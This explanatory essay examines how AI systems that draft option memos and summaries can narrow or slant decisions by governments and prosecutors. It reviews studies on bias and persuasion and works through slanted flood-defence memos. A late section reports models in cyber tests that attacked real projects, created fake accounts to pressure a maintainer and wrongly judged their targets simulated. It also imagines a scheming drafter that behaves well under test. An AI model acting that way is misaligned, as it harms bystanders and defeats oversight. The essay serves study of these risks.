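An engineer with the only finished draft keeps his advantage until someone else completes a rival plan. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a rival plan in minutes. This helps a mayor with a closed bridge only if the draft includes an option she does not already have and does not favour one option without her noticing.

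A draft can favour one side because the model picked up an unintended tendency in training, because someone instructed the model to favour that side, or because the model is pursuing a goal of its own. Experiments on drafting have mostly tested the first two causes, and their designs could not reveal the third.

### How varied are the options?

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) measured which topics models from the major families raise when they write about climate change, and found that they restrict the range of solutions. They did the same for poverty and homelessness, under-reporting structural remedies such as reforming how landlords operate. A mayor who asks for options on homelessness might therefore get several kinds of income support and nothing about evictions. The paper measured the models' text, so the effect on a mayor's decision is an inference, but a plausible one because people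 seldom notice a missing option.

Research on product design and creative writing also finds that models produce less varied work than people do. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), people were on average more willing to buy products devised by a model than products devised by humans, but the model's ideas were more alike. With few exceptions, newer models lost less variety. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), three models imitated different writers in a metaphor task. When they wrote in English, every set of simulated writers was less varied than every human group, and the models approached human variety only by writing less fluently.

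Models produce uniform lists of options partly because of how people prompt them. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's early ideas constrain its later ones, as they do in humans. Telling the model to reason in steps reduced this effect, and combining that with a second prompting strategy produced ideas more varied than people's. However, an official in a hurry will probably type a short prompt and accept the first answer.

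Similar lists do the most harm when many advisors use the same model. Suppose four advisors work separately on the bridge, and each has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of a ferry. The chance that at least one will list it is 76 per cent. If all four rely on a model that gives them the same list, the chance falls to 30 per cent, but the mayor still receives four memos and may take their agreement as confirmation. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* suggests pooling ideas from different companies' models, which would help if at least one of the models lists the ferry.

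### Advice in a crisis

Models also differ in which options they recommend. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) gave several models foreign-policy scenarios and found that three of them (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B) recommended escalation significantly more than the others. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the rankings are out of date, but a ministry still has to check whether its own software has similar tendencies that nobody asked for.

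Other tests disagree about how warlike models are. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), framing a situation as a loss made models take more risks in nearly every geopolitical scenario, as it does with people. Yet they chose the option labelled "escalate" only once in more than 700 decisions. Models were more warlike in Kenneth Payne's crisis simulation, in which leading models ran opposing states over many turns. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, and threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. Under pressure the models reduced the violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

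The two results may both be right, since a model choosing from a short menu has no opponent who answers each threat with another. The absence of concessions is the more worrying finding for option memos, because a model that never concedes in a simulation might also leave concession off a list of options. Johnson's planners similarly never properly developed the case for withdrawal from Vietnam. However, Payne measured the moves that models made, not the options they would list for someone else.

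*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites research showing that rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changes the models' decisions. It therefore repeats each scenario, shuffles the order of the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. A memo from a single run is a poor guide to what a model usually recommends. An official who dislikes the first memo can also reword or rerun the prompt until the model recommends what he wants, then send only that version to the minister.

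### Memos for prosecutors

The experiment closest to a real option memo concerns American prosecutors, who typically choose after an arrest between filing charges, sending the suspect to a diversion programme (such as treatment) and dismissing the case. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to write memos about this decision from 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offences.

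The researchers made 30 copies of each report with different names for the suspect, half typical of Black men and half of white men. They also made a flawed version of each report by adding anything from a small inconsistency to an unconstitutional search or evidence that the suspect was innocent. The model wrote 30 memos on every copy for each of four prompts, which were short or detailed and came from a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. This produced more than 140,000 memos, each scored for how strongly it favoured charges.

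Pulvino and colleagues expected racial bias but found almost none. The average score favoured charges for nearly every report and prompt, and the only exceptions were cases with severe flaws. Writing as a prosecutor raised the score by about 7 points out of 100 under the detailed prompt. Using the short prompt raised it by about 11 points when the model wrote as a defence lawyer. The regression implies that flaws also changed the score.

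| Flaw added to the report | Detailed prompt, defence | Detailed prompt, prosecutor | Short prompt, defence | Short prompt, prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | −4.0 | −4.1 | −1.8 | −2.5 |
| Moderate | −5.8 | −6.1 | −1.2 | −2.6 |
| Severe | −35.2 | −31.7 | −15.0 | −27.7 |

The moderate flaws could make evidence unreliable or inadmissible, so a drop of 6 points or less is the clearest sign that something was wrong. The high scores for the original reports are harder to judge, because the experiment had no memos by human prosecutors for comparison and charging may be the usual response to many of these cases.

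The defence prompts are weaker evidence of a tilt than they look because they were about what defence counsel should expect the prosecutor to do. A high score could reflect an accurate forecast made from the defence's perspective.

The prompts also set the agenda by listing different options. The prosecutor's short prompt gave the options as filing charges or dismissing the case, while the detailed one gave them as filing charges or referring the suspect to diversion and dismissing the case. This may explain some of the difference between their scores. A busy prosecutor who types the short version has left out diversion before the model starts drafting, and the supervisor who reads the memo may never see the prompt.

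Pulvino and colleagues suggest that the tilt comes from training data, since charging documents and police reports favour the prosecution and dismissed cases produce fewer documents. If so, the bias is unintended. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer models probably reason better about evidence. They may still have such default preferences, which a user would discover only by testing the model on cases where the right answer is known, as Pulvino and colleagues did with the flawed reports.

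### What a summary leaves out or softens

A memo based on a police report is partly a summary, so the same experiment shows how a summary can mislead. In one shoplifting case, the report mentioned the defendants "paying for the items". The memo left this out and listed their failure to pay as a weakness for the defence. In a drug case, the memo mentioned that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine, but still concluded that the prosecution was likely to go ahead.

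The first memo leaves out a fact that the second one includes but plays down. A supervisor can catch the softened fact by reading carefully, but to find the missing one she would have to read the police report, which the memo was supposed to save her from doing. Softening seems to have been common, since detailed prompts often led the model to mention legal problems, yet the scores fell sharply only when the flaw was severe.

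A model can also add emphasis that the source does not support. More than 40 per cent of the detailed memos for prosecutors touched on public safety, although the offences were minor and the reports gave no criminal history. This figure comes from a search for words such as "risk", "serious" and "prevent", so it probably includes some harmless sentences.

Research on summaries suggests that the problem extends beyond law. Trienes and colleagues (2025), cited by Pulvino and colleagues, found that models rank the importance of information consistently, but that their rankings correspond only weakly to what people consider important. Omissions that result from these rankings are more dangerous than random ones, because a second summary from the same model will tend to leave out the same facts.

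### Biased assistants and the people who use them

An official who drafts with an AI assistant still decides what goes into the memo, so a slant in the assistant's text matters only if it influences the official. Research on this question grew quickly after *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant's position influenced both what people wrote, as judged by 500 independent raters, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

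*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) used 1,291 writing sessions on the same subject and 19 interviews to study how an AI assistant's suggestions influence writers. The assistant offered a suggestion whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Many writers began deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought. They felt in control because they could reject anything, but they could not choose which ideas they saw. The paper compares the assistant's influence to agenda setting by newspapers.

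When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high. For a topic that would otherwise appear in 10 per cent of essays, that would mean about 31 per cent. When the researchers counted only text that people had written themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Some writers took up a topic to argue against the suggestion. These figures are correlations, since an assistant also responds to what the writer has already typed, but people who wrote with the favourable assistant drifted towards different topics from those who wrote with the critical one.

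Similarly, an official might reject an assistant's case for closing a bridge but still spend a paragraph of his memo on closure. He may never think of a ferry, which he would otherwise have written about.

#### Do warnings help?

A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, tested whether people can protect themselves from an AI writing assistant's influence on their opinions. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the study had 2,582 participants in two experiments. In the first, people wrote about standardized tests in education with an assistant that favoured the tests. Their opinions were then nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who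 accepted none of the assistant's words.

Another group read the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before writing, and this had a weaker effect. A minister who reads a finished memo is more like the people who read the list, while the official who drafts it is more like those who wrote with the assistant. The assistant may therefore influence the official more than the minister, and the official may pass on its view as his own honest opinion.

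In the second experiment, people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some of them about the assistant's bias beforehand and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Similarly, in the fault-tree experiments, doubting the source did not help people think of the missing branches. Warned writers know that the suggestions favour one side, but the warning does not give them the other side's arguments.

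#### Dividing a budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested decisions as well as opinions. The researchers asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor and divide money among four services. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and submitted a final version. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to take a liberal or conservative line, without telling the participants. The largest average changes, in percentage points of the budget, were among people whose chatbot took the other party's side.

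| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Compared with people who used a neutral chatbot, both groups showed shifts that were statistically clear for education spending and marginal for welfare. On a $60 million budget, 5.7 points is $3.4 million, nearly as much as the parks director gained by splitting his line in two.

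The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as security and veterans' sacrifices for the conservative chatbot and a fairer society for the liberal one. This is emphasis framing, but the chatbots also gave explicit advice, since 48 per cent of participants asked the chatbot what it thought of the budget. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the emphasis from that of the advice.

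About 54 per cent of people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and they changed their answers about as much as those who did not. The groups were small, and the participants who noticed may have differed from the rest, so the experiment that deliberately warned participants is better evidence. People who said they knew more about AI than average were slightly less affected on a few measures.

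In a separate task about obscure political topics, Fisher and colleagues found that even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on two topics that liberals usually support, multi-family housing and a wildlife law. They had not planned this effect, and it might come from an unintended bias in the model. People who learn about a housing policy for the first time might also tend to like it, whoever explains it.

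#### From volunteers to officials

All of these experiments on people used volunteers recruited online, who had little at stake and spent a short time on the task. The experiments measured the immediate effects of bias that the researchers had added deliberately, often in a strong form. An official who knows his subject might resist the bias better, as experts do when options are missing. But he would also use the assistant every day, and Dolan notes that nobody knows whether repeated exposure adds to the effect.

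Officials already have access to AI tools that draft and summarise. Pulvino and colleagues describe start-ups that offer prosecutors software to draft charges and memos, one of which promises to cut a day's work to an hour. In a 2025 Thomson Reuters survey they cite, 74 per cent of legal professionals whose organizations use generative AI named summarising documents as a use, and 59 per cent named drafting briefs or memos. Fisher and colleagues report that AI assists policymakers with foreign policy in China, drafting laws in the United States and parliamentary information in South Africa, though their source dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. A military staff could also use a model to generate courses of action. Planners with time to work out only one plan properly might then produce three equally polished ones, and the commander could no longer tell from the level of detail which one they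 had checked.

### When an AI system reads the options

AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, now read some option lists. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents based on 17 models choose between pairs of products in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. Thirty people chose from the same pairs.

The people chose the product they saw first about 4 percentage points more often, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product 89 points more often, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it 35 points less often. Adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" made people about 10 points more likely to choose a product, while its effect on the agents ranged from −4 to +37 points.

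Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people, but only eight of the 17 models compared with human data responded more strongly than people to these added lines. The other nine responded less. The effect on agents reached as much as 62 points when both products had the same price and rating, but no people were tested on that version. The agents also had no information about what the user wanted. When the researchers told them that the user distrusted experts' recommendations, the added lines had almost no effect. A mayor who delegates a choice can therefore partly protect herself by stating her criteria first.

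Adding an option can also change how a model compares the others. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that gives each option on a list a probability of being correct. The tasks included sorting bank customers' questions by subject. Every type of added option shifted the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, even when the new option got almost no probability. The typical shift would turn even odds into odds between 55 to 45 and 63 to 37.

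An added option that resembled the rival took probability away from the rival, whereas in people a decoy helps the option it resembles. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed the influence of the list, but the model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Unlike most policy choices, these tasks have correct answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's score for an option depends on that option alone.

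People who write for AI readers may already be adapting to them. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. After ChatGPT's release, the listings contained significantly more information that a model could use to decide whether to select a product. A study with human readers found little or no change in how useful the listings were to them. The data cannot show whether sellers did this deliberately. A department that knows a minister's office uses AI to summarise the department's papers would have a similar reason to write for the model, and the minister might see nothing unusual in the original.

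## Whether an AI could steer decisions through the memos it drafts

A biased assistant can shift what people write and how they divide a budget. The claim that an AI system could steer a government by drafting its option memos goes further, and it rests on five premises:

1. Decision-makers mostly choose from the list in front of them.
2. Whoever drafts the memo controls that list.
3. The AI drafter has a consistent leaning.
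4. The leaning does not show in any single memo.
5. No rival source corrects it.

If all five premises hold, decisions will drift towards whatever the system favours, whether or not anyone planned it. If each premise held independently in 80 per cent of decisions, all five would hold together in about a third. But they are probably not independent. The risk is greatest in rushed decisions, because a minister is then more likely to accept the list, her official is more likely to accept the AI's draft, and neither is likely to consult anyone else.

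### One decision, three memos

Suppose a severe storm would flood 900 homes in a coastal town. The minister responsible has six real options. She would prefer to spend at most $100 million, but she could ask for more.

| Option | Cost ($ million) | Households spared a flood | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning system | 5 | none, but people can leave in time | 1 |
| Repair the sea wall | 30 | 300 | 2 |
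| Raise the sea wall | 90 | 600 | 5 |
| Restore the salt marsh | 90 | 2/3 chance of 900, 1/3 chance of none | 5 |
| Move the residents inland | 180 | 900 | 8 |
| Build a tidal barrier | 300 | 900 | 10 |

An AI system could draft any of three memos for her, each true in every sentence.

The first memo lists the warning system, the higher wall and the barrier. The warning system would not keep any home from flooding, and the barrier costs more than three times as much as the wall, so she raises the wall. The memo puts the favoured option between two less attractive ones, but it also leaves out the repair and the marsh, which would have been serious competitors.

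The second memo lists all six options and describes each by the number of households that will be flooded. If she raises the wall, 300 will be. If she restores the marsh, there is a two-thirds chance that none will be and a one-third chance that 900 will. She chooses the marsh. With this loss wording, the square-root rule from the disease problem gives the wall a score of −17.3 and the marsh −10. If the memo had given the number of households spared instead, the wall would have scored 24.5 and the marsh 20.

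The third memo gives the warning system and the repair a row each and groups the other four options in a single row called "major works", costing $90 million to $300 million and taking 5 to 10 years. It also adds a criterion, that the work be finished within three years. Only the repair both meets this criterion and spares anyone a flood, so she repairs the wall. The grouping and the added criterion steer her decision, even though the memo mentions every option and the criterion is sensible, since the storm could come next winter.

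None of these memos is certain to work. Judging by the experiments on politicians, loss wording might change a choice like this 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The third memo fails if the minister cares more about the next fifty years than the next three. But an official who checked each memo against the table would find no errors.

### Who controls the list?

Nutt's study of managers, most of whom considered only one plan, supports the first premise well. But leaders can reject a list of options or ask for another, as Bush did over Iraq. They may also be growing more suspicious of the people who write the lists. The Institute for Government's *When trust is lost* (2026) reports that British ministers have lost trust in the civil service. In the fault-tree experiments, though, doubting the source did not help people think of what was missing. A minister who distrusts her officials may also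 consult a chatbot instead.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in an interview that he often uses chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions. He said he gives the chatbot unstructured thoughts, asks it to structure them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the answer and repeats the process, usually four or five times. His ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Someone who works this way does more than choose from a list, but the model supplies part of the list and its first structure.

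The second premise is stronger where AI produces the options directly. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such system. More often, an official asks an AI for a draft and then edits it. Martin (2026) argues in *The AI Law Professor* that a lawyer who starts from an AI draft has already let the machine choose the direction, and that everything afterwards is editing. He bases this on experiments in which a random number from a roulette wheel influenced people's estimates, a task quite different from writing a legal memo.

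An official who writes the prompt, revises the draft and signs the result is arguably still the agenda setter. Some governments also restrict what staff may delegate to AI. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools but not to generate answers for members of parliament or the media. Such a rule keeps a person in charge of the wording, but it may do less to protect the choice of options if staff can still ask a chatbot for ideas before they write. Writers in Bhat and colleagues' study could reject any suggestion but could not choose which ideas they saw.

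### What does the system lean towards?

The models in *Narrowing the Horizon* and the prosecutors' memo study kept favouring the same kinds of answer, which supports the third premise. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how four AI systems divide social budgets in Spain and Germany, concludes from earlier research that models have implicit political preferences.

But a model may slant its advice towards its reader's views instead of towards one policy. AlgorithmWatch asked a model to help a policy analyst answer two emails about regulating AI. One came from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and raised the concern that weak rules would entrench large companies. The other came from the office of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right politician, and raised the cost of complying with sweeping rules. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported.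 The model answered that the evidence favoured strong regulation in the first reply and caution in the second, with medium confidence each time.

AlgorithmWatch attributes this to the change of politician, but the worries stated in the emails also differed, so the name may not be the cause. The tests were small, and similar changes often made no difference. Still, a drafter that agrees with everyone would strengthen whatever each minister already believed instead of pushing them in the same direction, so the danger differs from the one in the argument.

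In another of AlgorithmWatch's tests, a model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, but at 0.58 when the prompt credited it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's explanation was that the argument was implausible coming from that source. Many people would instead take an opponent's change of mind as a sign that the argument is good. An AI drafter that consistently judged arguments this way would play down advice from anyone who had broken with their own side, whether left or right.

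### Finding a leaning in a thousand memos

The flood memos show how a single document can be slanted without containing an error, as the fourth premise requires. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, looked for this kind of harm in medicine. They recruited 162 people online who said they had medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis and could then change their answers. Of those who started with the right answer, 5.6 per cent switched to a wrong one even though the model's answer was right. One had focused on a phrase in the analysis, and another on a complication it mentioned.

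The same experiment also gives reason for optimism, because participants' accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent and every model helped more often than it harmed. With GPT-5.1, people corrected a wrong answer in 25.6 per cent of trials and abandoned a right one in 2.4 per cent. A minister might reasonably accept some slant in return for better analysis. However, Cheng and colleagues could count the harm because exam questions have right answers, and nobody can count it that way for a choice between a sea wall and a marsh.

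A large collection of memos can reveal a bias that is undetectable in any one of them. Suppose a neutral drafter would make the cheaper of two options look better half the time, and an AI drafter does so 60 per cent of the time. In 20 memos, the AI would be expected to favour the cheaper option 12 times and the neutral drafter 10 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In 1,000 memos, the expected counts are 600 and 500, and chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 30.

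This test needs someone to collect the memos and, harder still, to decide what a neutral drafter would have written. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, compared four ways of using language models to analyse 63 United Nations documents. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, and they think people should make the choice because it shapes the evidence a government acts on. If analysts can't identify a neutral way to read documents, they will also struggle to agree on a neutral memo.

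### Are there rival sources?

The fifth premise looks plausible when many offices use the same software. The Pentagon's AI portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon plans to add more models, so two offices that use the portal will not necessarily get the same list. But AlgorithmWatch warns that chatbots' answers may converge if officials prompt them in similar ways, a convergence that a manager who reviews one official's work at a time cannot detect.

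Rival sources can also disappear gradually. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, warn that policymakers who rely on models may lose some of their ability to analyse and draft, and may come to depend on systems they do not control. A department in that position could no longer produce the competing memo that would expose a slant. The paper does not measure how far this loss of skill has gone.

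In most governments today, an AI's memo would have many rivals. A finance ministry will ask why the sea wall costs $90 million, the residents will lobby against relocation, and a newspaper may interview an expert on marshes. Druckman's framing experiments suggest that such rivals help, but secret and technical decisions attract few of them. A leader may also ignore a warning, as Johnson did when McGeorge Bundy pointed out that the case for leaving Vietnam was missing.

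### An AI drafter and a human staff

Human staff also write slanted memos, so an AI drafter is a new problem only where it differs from them, for example in volume. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the summer of 2025, a British government AI tool called Redbox had more than 6,000 users, who sent it 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because commercial products had become available.

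Volume matters more when the drafter always leans the same way. Suppose human drafters tip 200 of 1,000 close decisions, each drafter according to personal taste. About 100 will go each way, usually with a difference of less than 30. An AI system that tips only 50, but all in one direction, has a larger net effect. This example somewhat understates the net effect of human staff, because people in one profession often share a leaning. American officers, for example, all learn to pick the medium-risk plan.

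Human staff usually know the reader better than an AI does. Civil Service World's *The ministerial-civil service relations reset hasn't gone to plan* reports that former ministers praised officials' "antenna" for ministers' priorities. The Institute for Government thinks that a language model could offer a useful general guide to getting a policy adopted but would have limited insight into unspoken power relations in Whitehall. Many ways of steering a decision depend on this knowledge. The official who wanted to stop an invasion by adding a row about UN support had to know which two ministers would care. An AI system that a minister talks to for an hour a day might also learn this, if it keeps a record of the conversations. Framing and omission require much less knowledge of the reader.

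An AI drafter also has no visible career interest. A president who hears a general ask for more troops can take the general's job into account when judging the request. A minister reading an AI draft has no similar clue about which way it might be biased. The company that trained the model and the official who wrote its instructions may have interests of their own, but their names do not appear on the memo.

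AI drafters are in one respect easier to supervise than human advisers, because an office can store every prompt and draft. Historians needed secret recordings to correct Allison's account of the missile crisis. The office can also rerun a stored prompt with one detail changed, which it can't do with an adviser who remembers the first attempt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search on a scale that would be impossible with human staff. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four serious incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

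However, an option nobody mentioned is much harder to search for than an internet address, and the records are useful only if an office keeps and consults them. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that Britain's defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. Outsiders may have even less information. The British government released seven ChatGPT prompts by its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, after a request from New Scientist, but AlgorithmWatch says the government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious".

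### Do models have goals of their own?

The five premises require only that the AI lean toward some options. An AI that pursued a goal of its own would be harder to supervise, because it could adapt to the people checking it. Researchers have found troubling behaviour in recent models, though in tasks very different from drafting memos.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and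 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., October 2026) found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A month earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had found that this OpenAI model made such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

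In all these tests, the models broke limits while pursuing a task the researchers had given them, so the results do not show that the models had aims of their own. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), published in October, comes closer to that question. This research by the safety organization Apollo Research found that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will influence its later training. In the examples given, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed were its developers' own. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them by behaving well in training.

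Neither AISI's research nor Apollo's concerns option memos. Applying findings about hacking to drafting is a large extrapolation, since a drafter may have no tools except its text. Still, the AISI results suggest some caution about instructions, because an official who tells a system to get a proposal approved has given it a task it could complete by leaving out the alternatives. The results also suggest that asking the system whether its memo is fair is a weak check, because a model can answer questions about harm correctly and still act differently.

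### Leaders, events and unintended tilt

Sceptics can point out that people have overestimated drafters' influence before. The officials who included killing Soleimani among Trump's options did not expect him to choose it. The Treasury dropped its favoured plan for the banks within weeks of getting the money. Mackie doubted that even the manipulators Riker described had changed the results they claimed, although they knew their colleagues well.

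A possible case from April 2025 also fits this view. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the Trump administration's new tariffs, and several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked them how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the connection unprovable. The chatbots had also warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried many risks. If officials did take the formula from a chatbot, they ignored these warnings, which suggests that the chatbot did not control the decision.

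These limits apply mainly to decisions that attract attention, as the air plan did in the missile crisis. Most memos are about matters such as road repairs or grant rules, where a slight slant could persist for years because no president will intervene and no event will expose a missing option.

The main reason to think that unintended tilt is a larger problem than scheming is that researchers have already measured it in drafts and summaries, and it requires no plan, no knowledge of the reader and no concealment. AlgorithmWatch argues that officials also introduce their own assumptions when they phrase their questions, so a better model would not remove all of the tilt. Developers are only starting to trace the part that comes from training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

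On present evidence, that view is right about ordinary memos, but a system with a goal could do more damage with fewer slanted memos. An unintended tilt affects important and trivial decisions alike, and it reappears when someone reruns the prompt. A system trying to steer decisions could draft fairly for years, behave well whenever it detected a test, and slant only the memo for an important decision.

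## Rules and tests that expose a rigged set of options

Straw votes and discharge petitions help people who already know which option someone is keeping from them. A minister who reads a memo alone may not know that an option is missing, and she can't find out by checking each sentence against the facts. Britain and the United States therefore have rules that direct officials to consider alternatives before settling on a plan. A leader can also test a finished memo, or the system that drafted it.

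### Britain's longlist and shortlist

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* tells British officials how to compare options before they spend public money. They begin with an objective, preferably an outcome such as fewer flooded homes. An objective such as "a higher sea wall" would rule out every other solution before the comparison began. They then draw up a longlist, drop whatever fails the objective or another essential test such as affordability, and compare a shortlist of about five options in detail. They should record why each option did or did not reach the shortlist.

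The Treasury recommends that officials list possible choices of scope, solution, delivery, timing and funding, reject the unsuitable ones, and build options from the rest. In the Green Book's example of a road programme, the choices could combine into 576 plans, and 36 remain after the rejections. About four of those would join the existing arrangements on the shortlist.

This method can rule out a good option, because officials rate each choice assuming that the earlier choices they preferred will stand. Suppose they decide that a river crossing should ideally carry all vehicles, although cars alone would be acceptable. They then reject a ferry because it cannot carry lorries, even if a ferry for cars would have been the best plan overall. The flying club's series of questions could eliminate a popular fleet in the same way.

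The shortlist always includes the fallback, which the Treasury calls business as usual. Officials must describe it fairly, since overstating its costs would make any action look attractive. The shortlist typically also has a "do minimum" option that only just meets the objective, so that a reader can see what extra spending buys. The rest are the officials' preferred plan and more and less ambitious versions of it. If the coastal town's objective is to spare at least 300 households a flood, the shortlist could look like this:

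| Place on the shortlist | Plan | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | patch the sea wall | existing budget |
| Do minimum | repair the wall | 30 |
| Less ambitious | raise the wall partway | 60 |
| Preferred way forward | raise the wall | 90 |
| More ambitious | raise the wall higher still | 140 |

All the plans are for the same wall, and the one officials prefer sits between a cheaper and a more expensive version. The Treasury lets officials add a different kind of option, such as restoring the marsh, but does not require it. They can therefore follow the advice on shortlists and still write a memo that puts their preferred plan in the middle.

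The record of rejected options is the better safeguard. The UK government's *Publishing business cases* requires published cases to include the complete shortlist, with its costs, benefits and risks, but readers could not learn about the marsh from the shortlist above. The Treasury also admits that officials are often tempted to skip the longlist.

### Alternatives in American environmental reviews

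Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a US federal agency must study the likely effects of any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The study must cover "a reasonable range of alternatives" and the harm that might follow from doing nothing. The agency does not have to choose the least harmful option.

In 2023 Congress limited the alternatives that agencies must study in environmental impact statements to those that are feasible and fit the project's purpose and need, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2023). *Federal Environmental Impact Statements* explains that an agency need not study any option that fails to meet the stated purpose. An agency can therefore ignore a railway if the purpose is to widen a road, but must explain why it rejects one if the purpose is to move 20,000 commuters.

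In 1991, a federal appeals court considered such a dispute over the Federal Aviation Administration's review of a plan for a cargo hub at the airport in Toledo, Ohio. The agency defined its goal as helping to launch the hub and studied only two options in depth, expanding the airport and doing nothing. The court accepted this short list.

Research on the rule has found that the listed alternatives are more often padding than real choices. Steinemann (2001), in *Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment*, concludes that alternatives often reflect an agency's agenda and its preference for the proposed project. Officials may informally drop better options before the formal study starts, and the public often joins too late to affect the list. Minnesota's stricter law forbids a project with significant environmental effects if a feasible and prudent alternative exists. *No Alternative*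 reports that analysis of alternatives has become increasingly rare even there.

These criticisms concern how agencies carry out the duty. They do not show that choices would be just as narrow without it. Showing that would require comparing similar projects with and without the rule. Enríquez-de-Salamanca (2025), in *Alternatives in environmental impact assessment*, argues that alternatives have to enter early, or the assessment risks becoming a mere authorisation. This fits Steinemann's finding and suggests that a rule about the final document takes effect too late.

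#### The changes of 2025 and 2026

An agency's duty to consider other options is now harder to enforce in court. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference" in environmental reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) says the ruling widens agencies' discretion and limits what courts may review. The case concerned which effects an agency must study, but a court that defers to an agency is also less likely to make it consider another option.

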